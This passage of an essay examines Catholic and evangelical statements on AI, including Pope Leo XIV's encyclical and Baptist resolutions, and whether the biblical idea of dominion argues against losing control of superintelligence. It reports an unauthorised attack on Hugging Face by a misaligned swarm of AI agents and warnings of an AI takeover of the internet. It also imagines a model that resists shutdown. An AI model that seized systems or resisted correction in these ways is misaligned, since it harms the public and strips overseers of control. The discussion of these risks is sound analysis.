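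It is also unclear how literally the commission means its gravest warnings. A news report on a parish website, stpatrick.cc, translates the Italian text as saying that humanity faces questions so radical that they threaten "its existence as we have known it up to now". The last phrase suggests a change in what humans are more than it suggests their extinction. The Star's *Vatican warns AI could lead to 'social control'* (2026), an AFP report, gave more prominence to manipulation than to survival. Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, led with the fear that people who put total trust in machines would exchange the living God for a "virtual God". A theologian may well consider that the worse disaster, but it could happen even if everyone stayed alive and comfortable.

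### Babel and Jerusalem in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his encyclical on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and the Vatican released it ten days later. The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to industrial capitalism and founded modern Catholic social teaching. The choice of date helps to explain why the letter deals at length with work, poverty and who holds power, and does not take up AI until the third chapter.

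Near the start, Leo contrasts two building projects. In Genesis 11, people who share one language start building a city and a tower that reaches heaven, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their language and scatters them. In the book named after him, Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, returns to ruined Jerusalem and organises its people to rebuild the walls, with each family or guild repairing its own section. Leo wants AI developers to follow Nehemiah by working with the people a project affects and respecting their differences, rather than imposing a single plan for their own glory as the builders of Babel did.

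Both groups build, so the contrast is not an argument against technology. It also complicates any appeal to the dominion mandate, because the same verse, Genesis 1:28, tells humans to fill the earth. The people of Babel disobeyed that command when they built their tower, an ambitious engineering project, so that they could stay in one place.

The Babel story is, however, a weak warning about catastrophe. The tower endangers nobody, God stops the work before it is finished, and the builders go on living elsewhere. Someone who expected God to step in before AI did any lasting harm could cite the story as support.

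Leo then applies Francis's concept of the technocratic paradigm to AI. He criticises a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", which he attributes to the desire for geopolitical or commercial dominance.

### Systems that nobody fully understands

Before describing AI, Leo admits that anything he writes about it may soon be out of date, and that everyone, including the people who design these systems, has only a limited understanding of how they work. He says AI is "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" because developers do not design every detail but create a framework in which the intelligence "grows". He concludes that we need more scientific research, along with moral and spiritual discernment.

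This is accurate, and people who expect the worst from AI use the same comparison. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also say that AI is grown, not crafted. They conclude that developers cannot choose what a system will want, and that nobody should build a superintelligence with present methods. Leo does not go nearly that far. Yet the garden language suits a stewardship argument, since in Genesis God puts Adam in the garden to guard it as well as to work it. Developers who do not know what they are growing likewise have a good reason to contain it.

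In the next paragraph Leo writes that AI has no body, experiences or moral conscience, feels neither joy nor pain, and cannot bear responsibility for consequences. AI systems, he says, "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", often faster than people can perform them, and "do not understand what they produce". He describes what their makers call learning as a statistical adjustment to data and feedback, without inner growth.

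The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, praises the first of these paragraphs but thinks the second is in some tension with it, though not quite a contradiction, because if nobody knows what goes on inside the systems, it is hard to be sure that they understand nothing. He answers the argument from statistics by pointing out that a human brain consists of atoms and particles that understand nothing, so simple parts do not prove that the whole is unintelligent. He grants that Leo, unlike secular sceptics, has an answer to this, because Leo believes that God gives each human an immortal soul in addition to a brain, a view Häggström considers coherent but false.

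Everything Leo says in that paragraph could be true of a machine that destroyed humanity. Whether a machine understands anything matters a great deal to whether people owe it kindness, but much less to whether it can kill them. A virus can kill people, though it has no body of experience or conscience and adapts by a process much cruder than learning. If a system chooses effective means to an end its makers did not intend, they are in danger whether or not it knows what it is doing.

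### Slowing down, alignment and disarmament

Leo's practical proposals begin with slowing down, which he presents as a form of care for the human family, much as Francis had asked the world to slow down in 2015. He wants political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. People who fear extinction also want more time, but they want it so that researchers can learn to control AI systems. A pause long enough for public consultation might be far too short to solve that hard scientific problem.

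The same difference appears in Leo's view of alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. He does not think alignment is enough. If a few people decide what counts as moral, "those who control AI will impose their own moral vision", and it will form a hidden foundation for everything their systems do. He therefore asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks that developers use, and for shared standards of social justice for judging them.

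Leo is right that a perfectly obedient AI would be alarming in the wrong hands, but he assumes that somebody will control it. Alignment researchers face two problems: whose values to give a system, and how to give it any values reliably. Leo addresses only the first. Yet he had just written that developers do not understand the internal workings of what they make. If so, they may fail to impose any moral vision, including one that a parliament had debated and approved.

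He then asks that AI be "disarmed", the word that he and earlier popes have used about nuclear weapons, and near the end of the letter he calls for an international effort to curb the technological arms race. He also wants decisions to kill to stay with humans, with a record of who made them. The nuclear comparison is natural for a pope whose predecessors had come to reject deterrence, but it has limits. Inspectors can count warheads and watch missiles being cut up, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes, and the same model may be able to both design drugs and find security flaws. An agreement would more likely have to cover the chips and data centres used for training, which are large and easier to find.

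Leo calls AI part of our common home in the paragraph about disarmament, using Francis's phrase for the earth in *Laudato Si'*. This is the most direct link between the two encyclicals. The International Theological Commission had also written that digital technology is no longer just a tool but "a real living environment". If Leo and the commission are right, stewards are answerable for AI as they are for rivers and soil, and AI's owners hold it for everyone's benefit. However, in Psalm 24 the earth belongs to God because he made it. People made AI, so a believer who says that it belongs to God needs a further argument.

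Leo supplies something like that step in the following paragraph, where he describes invention as sharing in God's work of creation. On that view, people invent things using abilities God gave them, and they hold the results in trust too. This is close to Philip Hefner's idea of the "created co-creator", and it gives Catholic engineers a religious reason to do their work. It also means that Leo can object only to how people build AI and what they use it for, not to AI simply because it is new or powerful.

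### Critics and defenders

Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the sharpest criticism of the encyclical in *What the Pope got wrong* (2026). He writes that Leo never discusses AGI or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists attach to it. He compares the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022 for its attention to biased algorithms, water use and control of data, which he considers real but well-worn problems. To address unemployment, the pope recommends retraining, which might help after a factory closes but not if AI takes over most work. Hashim notes that the Vatican had done better before. *Antiqua et Nova* covered both AGI and catastrophic risk, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, had warned that "the development of superintelligence cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight."

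Häggström agrees with the criticism made by Hashim and by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. He welcomes the encyclical as a whole and hopes the church will join an alliance against reckless AI companies. But he calls the omission of misaligned superintelligence "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging letter, and thinks readers will infer that the danger is too remote to deserve attention. He attributes the omission to Leo's denial that machines can be truly intelligent, since someone who believes that AI only imitates intelligence may easily suppose that it can never challenge humans for control of the world. Mowshowitz similarly argues that because the pope assumes AI will always be a tool, he does not have to ask what happens when it is far more capable than people.

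The denial cannot be the whole explanation, because the Vatican had combined it with a warning before. *Antiqua et Nova* also insists that AI is "a pale reflection of humanity", and that even an AGI which seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions, yet it says that the danger to humanity's survival deserves serious attention. Leo's assumption that somebody will always be in control seems a better explanation. If he pictures AI as an instrument of powerful people, he would naturally write about those people, as he does in most of his third chapter.

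Some readers have suggested a theological reason, the belief that Christ will return to a living humanity, which Wygnanski's critic also raised. An AI that kills everyone is hard to reconcile with that belief, whereas nuclear war, which Leo does mention, might leave survivors. The belief may make extinction harder for a Catholic to imagine, but Francis and Benedict shared it and still warned of humanity's self-destruction, as did the American bishops in 1983.

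Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of AI models, spoke when the Vatican presented the encyclical. Häggström thought Olah's very courteous address hinted that Leo was wrong about what AI systems lack. Hashim thought Olah spoke more clearly than the pope about the need to share AI's wealth across the world. That puts the church in an odd position, although an executive whose company expects to produce that wealth can easily call for sharing it in a speech.

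Häggström also reports that Leo or his staff very likely used AI to write large parts of the encyclical. He relies on analyses by two other writers, one of whom names Claude as the most likely model, and he calls the evidence overwhelming. Popes have long had help with drafting, including for *Rerum Novarum*, and an encyclical's authority comes from the pope who signs it. Häggström doesn't object to AI as a writing aid, but he is troubled that AI, whose values might conflict with ours, may have shaped advice on how humanity should handle it.

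One reader who commented on Hashim's article defended the pope, saying that present systems are still far from the ones Hashim wanted Leo to address. The reader argued that nobody knows whether AI progress will keep accelerating or level off, and that a pope who warned of dangers many people consider exaggerated might do more harm than good. The reader has a point, because a pope who predicts a catastrophe that does not come will find it harder to get a hearing for his next warning. But Leo could have followed *Antiqua et Nova* and said that the danger deserved attention without predicting anything. Another commenter asked whether the head of an AI company would rather receive a letter about water and data or one saying that no advanced model may be released until outsiders have tested it.

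A better defence is that much of what Leo asks for would reduce the risk of extinction, even though he never mentions it. An agreement to curb the race would give safety researchers time, whatever the governments' reasons for signing. But what such an agreement should forbid depends on which danger its drafters want to prevent. If many nations set up a joint project to build a superintelligence, published its ethical principles, consulted the poor and shared the profits, they would be building in Nehemiah's way and meeting most of Leo's conditions. If nobody knew how to control the superintelligence, the project could still end in the self-destruction that Benedict and Francis said the church must above all prevent.

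## Evangelical and Baptist statements on AI, 2019 to 2026

American evangelicals published a joint statement on AI almost six years before the Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova*. They have no pope to write encyclicals, so they have collected signatures and passed resolutions, as they did on climate. Leaders who oppose building machines that nobody can control have said little about Genesis, and loss of control hardly comes up in the evangelical writing that discusses dominion most. Dominion is nevertheless a good argument against losing control of AI, and the signers of the first statement came close to making it.

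### Why humans may not hand dominion to a machine

The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptists' public policy agency, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington on 11 April 2019. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) reported about 65 initial signers, among them J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. Russell Moore, who then led the agency, said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI. In 2010 he had hoped that the Gulf oil spill would galvanize conservative evangelicals.

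The signers agreed on twelve articles. The ERLC's guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), reprints them in full. Most of the dangers they name are misuses of AI, such as biased software, sexual uses, manipulative data collection and war crimes. The signers ask for human oversight or review of any lethal action, and they want the public to help shape AI policy instead of leaving it to developers or governments. They do not discuss human extinction or a system that resists correction. They describe using AI as God wills as an example of obedience to his command to steward creation. Christian advocates of building AI take this idea much further.

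In the first article, the signers deny that anyone should ever use technology to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God has entrusted "solely to humanity". They then deny machines human worth and moral agency, so their main concern was probably the special status of human beings. But if God gave the rule of the earth only to humans, then humans have no right to pass it to a machine, a conclusion the signers did not draw.

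In two later articles, the signers deny that humans can cede moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created", since God will judge only humans, both for what they do and for what their tools do. They add that AI, "even in a highly advanced state", should never receive the governing authority that God has granted to humans alone. *Image and Artifact*, an unsigned Christian statement of June 2026, warns makers and users of AI that "the machine did it" will be no defence on judgement day.

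Applied to superintelligence, the argument is that God gave dominion to humans and will judge them for how they use it. If humans lost control, machines would in practice control what happened to the earth, and humans could no longer correct them. Humans would still have to answer to God for a world they had stopped governing. On this view, anyone who brought this about, or recklessly risked it, would have given away something that belonged to God.

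This avoids the weakest point of the six-step stewardship argument, because a believer does not have to show that God wants the human race to continue. It locates the wrong in humans ceasing to rule, whether or not they survive, so it would condemn both a massacre and a gentle takeover in which AI kept everyone fed and healthy. It should also appeal to people who distrust talk of stewardship. A reader who takes "subdue" and "rule" as a command to build has good reason to want humans to keep ruling.

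*Antiqua et Nova* could support a similar objection, but only to a deliberate handover. The evangelicals' word "usurp" also suggests a seizure. Read strictly, however, their article is about how people *use* technology, and nobody uses an AI system in order to lose control of it. To extend the objection to accidents, a believer still needs the fifth step of the stewardship argument, that a duty not to breach a trust includes a duty to reduce the risk of breaching it.

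The line between AI helping people and AI ruling in their place is also hard to draw. Farmers let software steer their tractors, and nobody thinks they have given up their dominion. The signers welcome AI that informs and aids moral decisions. The most natural test is whether people can take the task back. A farmer who can switch off the tractor still governs his field, but people who could no longer stop or correct a system would have lost their dominion, however well it behaved. The test helps less with the slow dependence that worried the International Theological Commission, in which people can still switch the machine off but no longer know how to manage without it.

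A superintelligence that controlled energy, shipping and land use would also determine what happened to the fish, birds and livestock that Genesis 1 places under human rule, even if it had no use for them.

The signers weakened their own case in the last article. They expected AI that would "far surpass many human abilities", but said they did not fear the future because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or "supplant humanity as his image bearers". If nothing can take humanity's place, there seems to be little to guard. The first and last articles are consistent only if humans can lose their dominion while keeping God's image. That is a reasonable reading, since the first article would not need to forbid usurping human dominion if this could not happen. On this reading, the signers were confident that humans would remain God's image bearers but did not promise that they would stay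 in charge.

Early readers found other gaps. An evangelical AI scientist called the document disappointing in the Wall Street Journal's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019). David Brenner, a founder of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that it was strong in theology but "less strong on the practical issues". Tripp Parker, who led machine learning work at Amazon and had reviewed the text before publication, thought it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. Parker's complaint bears most directly on loss of control, because greed or pride could make a company hurry and hand dominion to a machine without wanting to.

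### The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023

On 14 June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans, whom Baptists call "messengers", passed a resolution on AI. Two weeks earlier, the heads of leading AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. McWhorter (2023) reported in *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI* that an ERLC spokesperson called the resolution the first definitive statement on the ethics of AI by a national denomination.

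The messengers warned of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" and complained that people often develop technology merely for profit and efficiency, to the detriment of human dignity. They said the fall had affected the development of AI, which partly answers Parker's complaint. They expected machines to surpass humans "in particular ways". They did not mention extinction or a loss of control, though the companies' own leaders had just raised the subject.

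The messengers' theology is mostly about the image of God. They cite Genesis 1:26–28 to show that humans are "the pinnacle of the created order", but never use the words "dominion" or "stewardship". The signers of 2019 had denied both that technology should usurp human dominion and that it could usurp God as the creator of life. The messengers kept only a version of the second denial, that no technology can usurp God's sovereignty. Only the first kind of usurpation is something people have to prevent, because the second cannot happen.

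They also quoted their confession of faith, which says God will bring the world "to its appropriate end" in his own time and way. This does not rule out human extinction from AI, though a Baptist could conclude from it that AI will not end the world first. The world would still exist without humans, and God's own way of ending it could include human folly.

The messengers asked leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with "the utmost care and discernment", but proposed no particular rule. Their best request was to themselves, when they resolved to shape AI in advance rather than respond after it had affected their churches and communities. The Convention had demanded more after the 2010 oil spill, when it asked the authorities to ensure that industry was never again caught without a plan. To meet the same request, an AI company would have to explain what it would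 do about a system it could not stop.

The ERLC restored the language of stewardship in its 2025 guide. Its research director, RaShan Frost, presents technology as an expression of the creation mandate to "cultivate and steward creation". The guide includes stewardship in its ethical framework, which it applies to problems a pastor is likely to meet, such as sermons drafted by AI, plagiarised schoolwork and a lonely teenager attached to a chatbot. This is sensible in a guide for churches, but it makes stewardship a virtue of people who use AI and requires little of those who build it. The guide also says that no technology catches God off guard and that much of the current hype is likely to level off.

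The national convention has not returned to the subject. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists the eleven resolutions it adopted in June 2026, and none is about danger from AI. The closest is about the church "in a digital age". The messengers insist in it that churches administer baptism and the Lord's Supper in person, according to the text in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026).

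### The letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025 two evangelical ministers outside the Southern Baptist leadership sent Donald Trump a much blunter open letter. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. In the letter, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they favour the rapid development of AI tools for medicine and other practical uses, but oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

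They support this with warnings from the industry more than with scripture. They cite AI researchers who fear massive human suffering, Bill Gates on unemployment, and a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI might plausibly end the world but would produce great companies along the way. They also appeal to wisdom, describing religion as "a type of compounding wisdom over the centuries", and to providence, which they believe has made Trump the world's leader in time to guide AI. They do not mention Genesis, God's image or the stewardship of creation.

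Moore and Rodriguez use providence to urge a president to act, though believers often cite it as a reason not to worry. They tell Trump that God has positioned him for "such a time as this", a phrase from Esther 4:14. In that verse Mordecai warns Queen Esther that if she stays silent, help for the Jews will come from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. He is sure that his people will survive, yet he still holds her responsible for what she does. Kane and Perry left this combination of beliefs out of their experiment on God's control of the earth. The ministers don't explain the allusion, and many readers will see it only as a compliment. Still, the story would suit a believer who thinks that God will never let humanity die out but that its leaders must answer for endangering it.

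The rest of the letter is harder to reconcile with the warning. The ministers want AI development to accelerate "responsibly", and write that America must win the AI race because "There is no alternative." Whether they contradict themselves depends on what the race is for. A country could win a race to make the best medical software without building anything uncontrollable. But Perrigo, in his *Time* article *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, reports that Trump had accepted the idea of a race with China to artificial general intelligence. The winner of that race might be the first to build what the ministers oppose. They do not say what America should do if China came close, or suggest an agreement between the two countries.

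They asked Trump to set up an advisory council, or use an existing body, in which religious people and ethicists would help consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. This modest request still went against the administration's approach, and they may have flattered Trump so that he would listen. Perrigo points out that Trump's chief adviser on AI, David Sacks, had warned that regulation would threaten America's lead, and that several White House advisers dismissed the danger of AI escaping human control.

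The Future of Life Institute, a secular organisation that campaigns to reduce existential risk from AI, helped promote the letter. According to Perrigo, the institute's representatives shared the letter with journalists. The institute also hosts the text and collects further signatures. Secular foundations had backed the Evangelical Climate Initiative in a similar way. The institute's help makes the letter weak evidence of a spontaneous movement in the churches, though it does not mean that the ministers were insincere.

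Reports differ on how many people signed. Perrigo mentions only Moore and Rodriguez. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* says "about a dozen" prominent evangelicals signed, and Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders a week later. By January 2026 the institute's page listed 32 names. The figures probably differ because the letter stayed open for signatures and because some reporters counted only its leaders. The 32 names include Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, but also a retired English vicar and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father", so the letter's influence depends on a few well-connected men.

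### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Five months later some of the same leaders went further and backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, and The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signers. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists three religious figures among the notable signers: Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim and Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti. It is a version of the institute's announcement, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which had stayed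 neutral on climate change.

Moore repeated the main sentence of his letter to Trump and called superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". In May he had said there was no alternative to winning the AI race, but he was now asking for a ban on these machines, which many competitors in that race wanted to build. Kim was milder, saying that racing to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" would put AI's benefits at risk and that people should not rush to build machines they cannot control.

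Kim and Moore also signed a joint statement by Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the signing to the same day, but Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* dates it a day later. Ryan Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), also signed. The American Security Foundation organised the summit and the statement, according to EPPC (2025).

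The Rome signers wrote that people have a responsibility, to God and to themselves, "to steward our humanity and our world". They later set what they called a moral red line, that nobody should develop superintelligence until humans agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". Of all these documents, theirs comes closest to the stewardship argument. It also gives some support to the third step, since people who must steward their humanity as well as the world can hardly be free to let it perish. But the signers may have meant human dignity more than human survival, and they based the red line on the claim that AI can serve humanity only if it remains a tool, not on stewardship.

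Kristine Torjesen, who signed for the science and faith organisation BioLogos, cited Genesis 2:15 and the care of creation to argue that careless use of AI would worsen environmental and health problems, according to Christian Daily. Tyler Deaton, founder of the American Security Foundation, told the summit that AI was "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom", Deseret News reported. The signers evidently agreed on the red line but not on the main danger.

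*A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* essay published the following July, gives an account of God's image that strengthens the argument from dominion. Kim notes that kings in the ancient Near East claimed to be the image of a god to justify their power. Genesis gives that royal status to everyone, "man and woman, slave and sovereign". If so, every human being shares in the rule of the earth, and the directors of an AI company have no right to gamble with it on behalf of the rest.

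This gives the demand for public support a religious basis but also limits it. The October signers would allow superintelligence if scientists could control it and the public wanted it. If dominion is a trust from God, humans would have to keep control no matter how popular the technology became, because a majority can't give up an office that God gave to all of humanity.

Kim does not draw these conclusions. He writes that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake", which seems odd because he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. He probably had ordinary AI products in mind, and someone can consistently want guardrails for those and a ban on superintelligence.

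*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) makes more definite demands. Its endorsers call human control "non-negotiable" and repeat the call to prohibit superintelligence until the two October conditions are met. They also want off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on designs that could self-replicate, autonomously self-improve or resist shutdown. Kim and Moore endorsed it, as did Kelly Monroe Kullberg of the American Association of Evangelicals. The list of institutions includes Moore's organisation but not the NAE, so Kim appears to have spoken for himself. The declaration contains almost no theology, which helps to explain how the Future of Life Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and Steve Bannon could all endorse it. Evangelicals looking for a theological case for such controls could start with the 2019 statement on dominion.

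### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, staff at AI companies began to talk publicly about extinction. Jacob Coxon resigned after doing research at two of the leading companies for three years. According to *What are the odds you should worry about AI?* (Monte, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and were building it anyway. A safety researcher who had not resigned put the odds of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than one in ten. Another said that the more senior people were, the more afraid they seemed.

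The British newspaper Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* attributes the estimate to a leading researcher at Anthropic. The estimate is one person's judgement, and no experiment could confirm it. METR found in October that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but this does not refute the estimate, because METR was assessing existing models and the researcher was forecasting over a decade.

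Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He discussed biological weapons and cyberattacks, but his main concern was losing control of AI. In July a swarm of AI agents had attacked the AI development platform Hugging Face without authorisation. Amodei warned that within a year a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause a financial catastrophe. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the idea of slowing down. In Britain 70 members of Parliament from several parties asked the prime minister to support a bill on superintelligence and seek an international agreement prohibiting it.

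Evangelicals Now consulted several Christian scientists and thinkers, who were divided. Gavin Merrifield, who leads the British society Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their investments looked shaky. John Wyatt of the AI Christian Partnership thought that talk of human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, was more worried about pride. He said that people since Babel had used technology to seek fame, fortune and security apart from God, and he advised caution.

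Merrifield is right to ask what the companies gain from their warnings, but his suspicion does not explain why a researcher would resign, and he acknowledges that people outside the industry had urged caution for years. Wyatt's distinction between extinction and catastrophe is more useful, since Amodei's example is a financial disaster that humanity would survive. A believer who accepts Wyatt's view would have little use for an argument about human extinction, but could still object on grounds of dominion to machines that had seized the internet.

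David Watts, a biophysicist, was the most sceptical. He called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist worldview, and argued that machines could replace humanity only through robots, which, unlike humans, need electricity. He added that rival superintelligent factions would probably end up fighting one another. His first point is compatible with alarm, since people who want to prohibit superintelligence also deny that it is inevitable. His second argument does not account for biological weapons, which can spread without robots. Humanity did live without electricity for millennia, but in far smaller numbers. A war between superintelligent machines, his third point, would not make the people living among them safe.

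Monte, writing for the independent site Baptist News Global on 17 September, addressed readers who had heard too many failed prophecies to trust another. "Your suspicion is not a flaw," she told them. "It is a form of stewardship." She asked them to keep it while they considered the researcher's estimate, and reminded them that Christians count the cost and that a shepherd leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one. In her argument, readers are stewards of their own judgement, which they should not squander on false alarms or withhold from real ones. This helps by giving sceptics a religious reason to examine the evidence. The shepherd is a less apt example, because he has already lost his sheep and is not weighing a one per cent chance of losing it. Counting the cost fits better, because in Luke 14 Jesus describes a man who works out whether he can finish a tower before he starts to build,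 and Coxon thought the companies had neglected that kind of planning.

### Alabama Baptists on the pace of development

In November 2026 the Alabama Baptist State Convention, meeting in Trussville, passed a resolution titled "On artificial intelligence, human dignity and faithful stewardship," which links stewardship to the speed of AI development. The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026) reports that the messengers adopted it without changes. The dangers in the newspaper's summary are deception, job losses and reliance on chatbots.

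*‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026) quotes the resolution at greater length. The messengers say that God commissioned humans to "exercise dominion over His creation as faithful stewards for His glory". They also describe AI as a tool that people should not fear "as a competitor to God's sovereignty". The signers of the 2019 statement said more broadly that they did not fear what was to come, whereas a Baptist who accepts the resolution's reassurance can still fear what AI might do to people.

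The messengers then urged elected leaders, together with developers, to ensure that the pace of development does not impair people's ability to "understand, test, and govern these systems". A legislator who took this literally would have to slow AI development whenever testing fell behind, much as Amodei had proposed in September. This request is stronger than the one the national convention made in 2023, and it follows naturally from dominion, since people cannot rule what they cannot understand or govern. But the messengers made it to serve the common good, truth and the dignity of work, and did not mention survival. They addressed it to leaders "at all levels of government" without saying who should decide when development had become too fast.

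## The dominion mandate as a reason to build AI

The Alabama Baptists took God's command to rule the earth as a reason to keep AI development at a pace people can govern. Other Christians take the same command as encouragement to build and use AI. Nearly all of them set limits, but mostly on how people use AI, and few discuss a system that nobody can stop.

### Subduing disease and doing good

Isaac Willour, who helps conservative investors lobby large companies, makes the case most directly in *A reflexive fear of AI doesn’t serve Christ*, an August 2025 essay in WORLD. He begins with *The Screwtape Letters*, in which C. S. Lewis's senior devil wants humans to be "haunted by visions of an imminent heaven or hell upon earth". Willour thinks Christian talk about AI too often falls into one of these visions. He asks instead whether Christians can use AI to serve humanity and further Christ's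 kingdom, and answers "a fairly obvious yes", because AI can help people translate the Bible and fight child pornography. He concludes that the dominion mandate "points to the rightful use of AI", and that Christians should be as unapologetic about using it for good as they are unafraid to combat evil.

Most people who fear superintelligence would give the same answer. The ministers who wrote to President Trump in May 2025 wanted useful AI tools too. Willour asks how Christians should use the products they already have, which doesn't settle what companies should build next. He admits that people misuse AI, such as students who hand their assignments to ChatGPT and users who fall in love with chatbots, but he does not consider a system that acts against its users' wishes. He also writes that only people who profit from trafficking or prey on children truly want work against trafficking and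 online predators to stop. That is fair about that work, but a careless reader could apply it to anyone who wants limits on AI. Willour also has a professional stake, since he uses Microsoft's Copilot in his campaigns against companies' diversity and environmental policies.

In a passage that Willour quotes near the end, Lewis's devil also says that God wants people to think about the future as much as they need to plan tomorrow's acts of justice or charity. This supports taking precautions with AI, because an engineer who works out today how to shut down next year's model is doing that kind of planning.

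In *AI and the Creation Mandate*, the Australian biblical scholar Michael Bird puts more weight on the word "subdue". His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Bird thinks it helps humanity subdue the microbial world and so fight the physical brokenness that came with the fall. DeWeese made a similar point about the defeat of smallpox. Bird also thinks AI helps creation care, because acoustic sensors can track endangered species and climate models can protect vulnerable people. A similar article, RealClearReligion's *How AI Can Improve Our Stewardship*, describes earlier cancer diagnoses and less wasteful farming as "foretastes of the abundance God ultimately intends".

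Bird sets more limits than Willour. He wants guardrails against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and he asks Christians to fight algorithmic bias as they would any other injustice. He adds that they must not "let AI become God-like in its power". This last limit applies to AI itself as well as to its users, and anyone who accepts it would have to oppose a superintelligence that ran the world.

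This rule fits badly with the rest of Bird's essay, though. He calls AI a tool, like a plough or a Bunsen burner, and compares it to a spade, which can be used to dig a field or hit someone over the head. A spade needs no rule against becoming godlike, so if AI needs one, the most powerful systems must differ from spades in some way that Bird leaves out. He comes closer to the difference when he quotes a post by the technology executive Ivan Zhao, which he considers a secular version of the creation mandate. Zhao describes human tools as "non-meatball forms of life" with varying degrees of vitality. That description doesn't suit a plough, but it allows for tools that act on their own.

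### A resource for the church, and a market

In a short article for the National Association of Evangelicals, Nicole Martin suggests that AI tools may simply be "resources of the earth intended by God to be stewarded by the Church". Martin, who was chief operating officer of *Christianity Today* when she wrote it, says that God gave humans dominion over the things they make as well as over animals. Genesis 1 does not mention human products, so she is extending the text. The extension is reasonable, and Pope Leo reached a similar result by describing invention as a share in God's work of creation. But if people are supposed to rule AI as they rule livestock, it follows, though Martin doesn't mention it, that they should not make an AI they cannot rule.

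Martin's own limits on AI are pastoral. She says Christians should refuse artificial relationships that would take the place of God's love, and should not let AI come between them and reading scripture. She compares AI to printing presses, microphones, telephones and computers, which all helped to spread the gospel. The printing press also helped to split the Western church, but people decided what to print. Her comparisons therefore prepare readers for social upheaval better than for a machine that makes its own decisions. Walter Kim, the president of the association that published her article, has since signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. He and Martin need not disagree, because she is writing about software that simplifies a pastor's week.

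Steele Billings, president of Gloo AI, goes beyond stewardship of existing tools. In a November 2026 interview for Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*, he said of AI that "we are called to shape it", and that most people do not see the "tidal wave of change" coming. Gloo, a Nasdaq-listed company, has a commercial interest in this message because it sells software and AI tools to churches and large religious charities, and churches that feel called to shape AI are likely customers. Albertson (2026), in *Faith Tech*, credits Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, with steering the company's push to lead religious organisations into the age of AI.

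Billings may well be sincere, and Gloo has put some effort into defining good AI. He led the development of its Flourishing AI benchmark, which measures how AI contributes to people's well-being, and the company runs an annual contest for programmers who build tools for the same purpose. These efforts imply a limit, because AI that harms people's well-being would fail the test. But a high score would not show that a system accepts correction. A model could give kind and sensible advice and still resist its makers' attempts to switch it off.

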